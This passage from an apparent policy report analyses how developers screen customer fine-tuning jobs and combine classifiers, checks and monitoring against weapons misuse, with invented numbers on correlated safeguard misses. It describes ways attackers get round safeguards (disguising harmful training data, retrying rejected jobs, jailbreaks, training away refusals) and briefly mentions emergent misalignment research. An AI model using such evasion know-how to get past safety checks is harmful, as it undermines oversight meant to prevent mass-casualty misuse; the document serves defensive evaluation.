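| 50 | 65 | Lack of ability, until a customer tunes the model | Stops some customers from producing a model above the threshold |
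| 70 | 75 | Refusals, filters and monitoring | Stops some customers from training the refusals away |

The model that scores 50 may depend on screening the most. Its developer did not need to build strong safeguards against weapons misuse before release, so a customer who trains it past 60 may face few safeguards other than screening.

The developer of the model that scores 70 already has strong safeguards, but fine-tuning can undo some of them. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which required tests showing that attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic warned that passing these tests might be "difficult or impossible" if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation.

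Safeguards outside the model are harder for customers to remove than those trained into it. Anthropic protects Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Fine-tuning the main model wouldn't change the classifiers, though a customer might be able to train the model to write dangerous answers that the classifiers don't recognise. If the classifiers still block dangerous answers from tuned models, the developer can rely less on screening.

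### How frameworks credit safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes a two-stage process typical of the industry body's member developers. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

At the second stage, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses safeguards, a way to measure their effectiveness and the level of effectiveness they must reach. The Safeguards Report covers the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different access conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

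OpenAI's case for its safeguards against malicious users has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI's examples of safeguards for these claims don't include screening customers' training data. The list is only illustrative, though, and screening would fit reasonably well under monitoring, where OpenAI suggests measuring the precision and recall of each detection system. Under the third claim, OpenAI lists fine-tuning as a form of access it might give to only some customers.

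OpenAI also describes its previous way of testing safeguards as flawed. It used to repeat the capability tests on the protected model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but users can find ways round them. Checking a fine-tuned model with standard questions has the same weakness. It can detect accidental damage to refusals, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe if a customer has trained it to behave well on such questions.

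The same critique points out that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't state how much assurance is enough. A screen that stops 90% of harmful fine-tuning jobs might or might not meet that standard.

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still listed screening fine-tuning data as a promising research direction, although OpenAI had been screening files since 2023. The Forum suggested that developers could send borderline data to human reviewers and compare each model before and after tuning. They would check for weaker safety behaviour and also for "suspicious capability enhancements", which OpenAI's 13 categories don't measure.

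### What published safety arguments rely on

We found no published safeguards report or safety case that counts fine-tuning data screening as reducing risk, though a system card from OpenAI, Google or Amazon might. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) relies on classifiers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, rapid repairs and the vetting of trusted users. Anthropic considers seven ways an attacker could get help from the model, including stealing its weights, but none involves a customer fine-tuning it. The report mentions data filtering and checks on tuned models only in an appendix, as part of Anthropic's older, baseline standard.

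The omission is unsurprising, because the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's customers could fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku. Clymer and colleagues also leave fine-tuning out of their example, which includes identity checks, classifiers and account bans. These omissions leave developers without a public example of the evidence that would justify relying on screening, though they don't show that screening fails.

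Anthropic's tests of its classifiers suggest what that evidence could look like. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. In a separate trial, 24 people with no biology experience planned how to acquire a virus. Those using a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, did no better than those with only the internet, while those with a helpful-only model did significantly better than both.

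A developer could similarly pay a skilled team to get dangerous training data past its screen, and record how long the team takes. It could then compare the tuned model with one trained on the same data without the disguise. Disguising the data might make the training less effective, as the jailbreak seems to have made the model less useful.

Clymer and colleagues show how to turn evasion times into an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker could make $Q$ harmful requests a day without safeguards, and that getting $r$ of them answered requires an extra $E(r)$ days of evading safeguards. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the attacker's chances of success after a given time without and with safeguards, then

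$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker needs $E(r)$ more days to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some attackers won't spend that long.

Fine-tuning could greatly reduce the time an attacker who needs many answers spends evading safeguards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project requires 40 answers and that an attacker without safeguards to evade could get two a day, finishing in 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds a day per answer, the project takes 60 days. If the attacker instead spends ten days getting a harmful fine-tuning job past screening, and the tuned model then answers everything, the project takes 30 days. An attacker willing to spend at most 45 days could therefore finish only by fine-tuning.

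A chat classifier can catch an attacker at any of those 40 requests, while a data screen has only one chance per fine-tuning job. Anthropic's challenge shows the value of repeated chances, since even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Keeping classifiers and monitoring active on tuned models therefore matters as much as screening the data.

### When several safeguards miss the same jobs

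Developers combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers submit 1,000 harmful jobs. Tested separately on all of them, data screening would miss 10%, the tuned-model check 20% and monitoring 30%. The number that gets past all three is

$$1000 \times P(S) \times P(C \mid S) \times P(U \mid S, C)$$

where $S$, $C$ and $U$ mean that screening, the check and monitoring each miss the job. The separate tests give $P(S)$, which is 10%. They don't give the other two factors, because the jobs that get past screening may be unusually hard for the check and monitoring to catch as well.

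| How the misses are related | Past screening | Also past the check | Also past monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 20 | 6 |
| The check misses every job that screening misses | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| All three miss the same 100 jobs | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same miss rates are thus consistent with stopping 99.4% of harmful jobs if the misses are independent, or only 90% if the check and monitoring miss every job that screening misses. The misses could also overlap less than they would if independent. At best, no harmful job would get past all three, and a developer could aim for this by focusing its monitoring on subjects that screening handles badly.

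Safeguards that check for the same harms in the same way are likely to miss the same cases. Microsoft, for example, checks both training data and tuned models' answers for the same four kinds of harm. If a provider used one classifier for both checks, and that classifier couldn't recognise dangerous virology, it would pass the training file and later the model's answers. A determined customer would also choose data and training methods that look harmless at every stage. Monitoring probably overlaps less with these two checks, because it also examines what people ask the model.

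The share of harmful jobs that pass screening also understates the problem, because customers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, someone who submitted ten versions of a harmful job would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail screening, and it tells customers which kinds of harm it found. Developers should therefore also measure how much time and money it takes to get a harmful job through.

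To measure the overlap, a developer could run test jobs with blocking turned off, so that jobs screening would have stopped still reach the check and monitoring. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar for account bans, where testers keep their accounts but incur a time penalty whenever the developer would have banned them.

A cheaper method is to train only the test jobs that screening misses. Suppose it misses 20 out of 200. If the check on the trained models then misses four of those 20, its miss rate among them is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 44%. That would rule out complete overlap between what screening misses and what the check misses. If the check misses all 20, it adds little to screening. Testers could then use the models that passed both as an attacker would, to see what monitoring catches. The developer should report the results by subject, because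 success at catching harassment is little evidence of success at catching misuse of virology.

The number of people who try is also unknown. At the same miss rates, a single attempt would have a 0.6% to 10% chance of getting through. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a single success could be too many. Until developers publish joint tests, it would be unwise to rely mainly on screening in a safety argument for a model that customers could train past a threshold.

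### Alternatives to relying on screening

**Identity verification** makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban. OpenAI required it for fine-tuning o4-mini. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a separate team try to get round the identity checks, and that experts estimate the effect of illegal methods the team can't use. Verification does little to stop a first-time offender or someone using a stolen account. It also requires legitimate users to give up some privacy, and shuts out those who can't or won't provide documents.

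**Restricting access to trusted customers** should reduce the number of harmful attempts. It is also less likely to fail in the same cases as a classifier, because the reviewer examines the organisation and not just the text. Microsoft restricts GPT-5 tuning in this way, and Amazon approves each Nova Forge subscription. Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after a similar check of their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. Vetting can help researchers whose legitimate work on pathogens would otherwise trigger false alarms. But manual review is slow and probably favours established companies over small firms and independent researchers. An approved customer's employee could also still misuse the model.

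Offering only older or smaller models can make an inability case possible again. If even the best tuned version stays well below every threshold, the developer doesn't need screening to prevent severe harm. Anthropic's choice of Claude 3 Haiku had this effect, as did OpenAI's decision to leave GPT-5 out of its self-serve service, although either company may have had commercial reasons. The drawback is that customers get a weaker model, and as newer models improve, a tuned old one may be less useful than an untuned new one.

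Restricting the training methods also limits what customers can train a model to do, and the provider can enforce the restrictions without judging anyone's data. Google offered only supervised tuning of Gemini in late 2025. OpenAI offered reinforcement tuning of o4-mini but didn't allow external graders at launch. Such restrictions do less to protect a model's refusals, which ordinary supervised training can weaken. Ruling out reinforcement tuning also excludes customers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

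Not offering fine-tuning removes the risk from customers' training. OpenAI is moving towards this for self-serve customers. But some customers lose a product they can't replace with prompts, particularly those who need the model to learn from thousands of examples.

Safety research would suffer too. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, and might have missed it if they had been limited to open models like those Domingues and colleagues tested. A developer that closes its service to ordinary customers could avoid much of this harm by keeping it open to vetted researchers.
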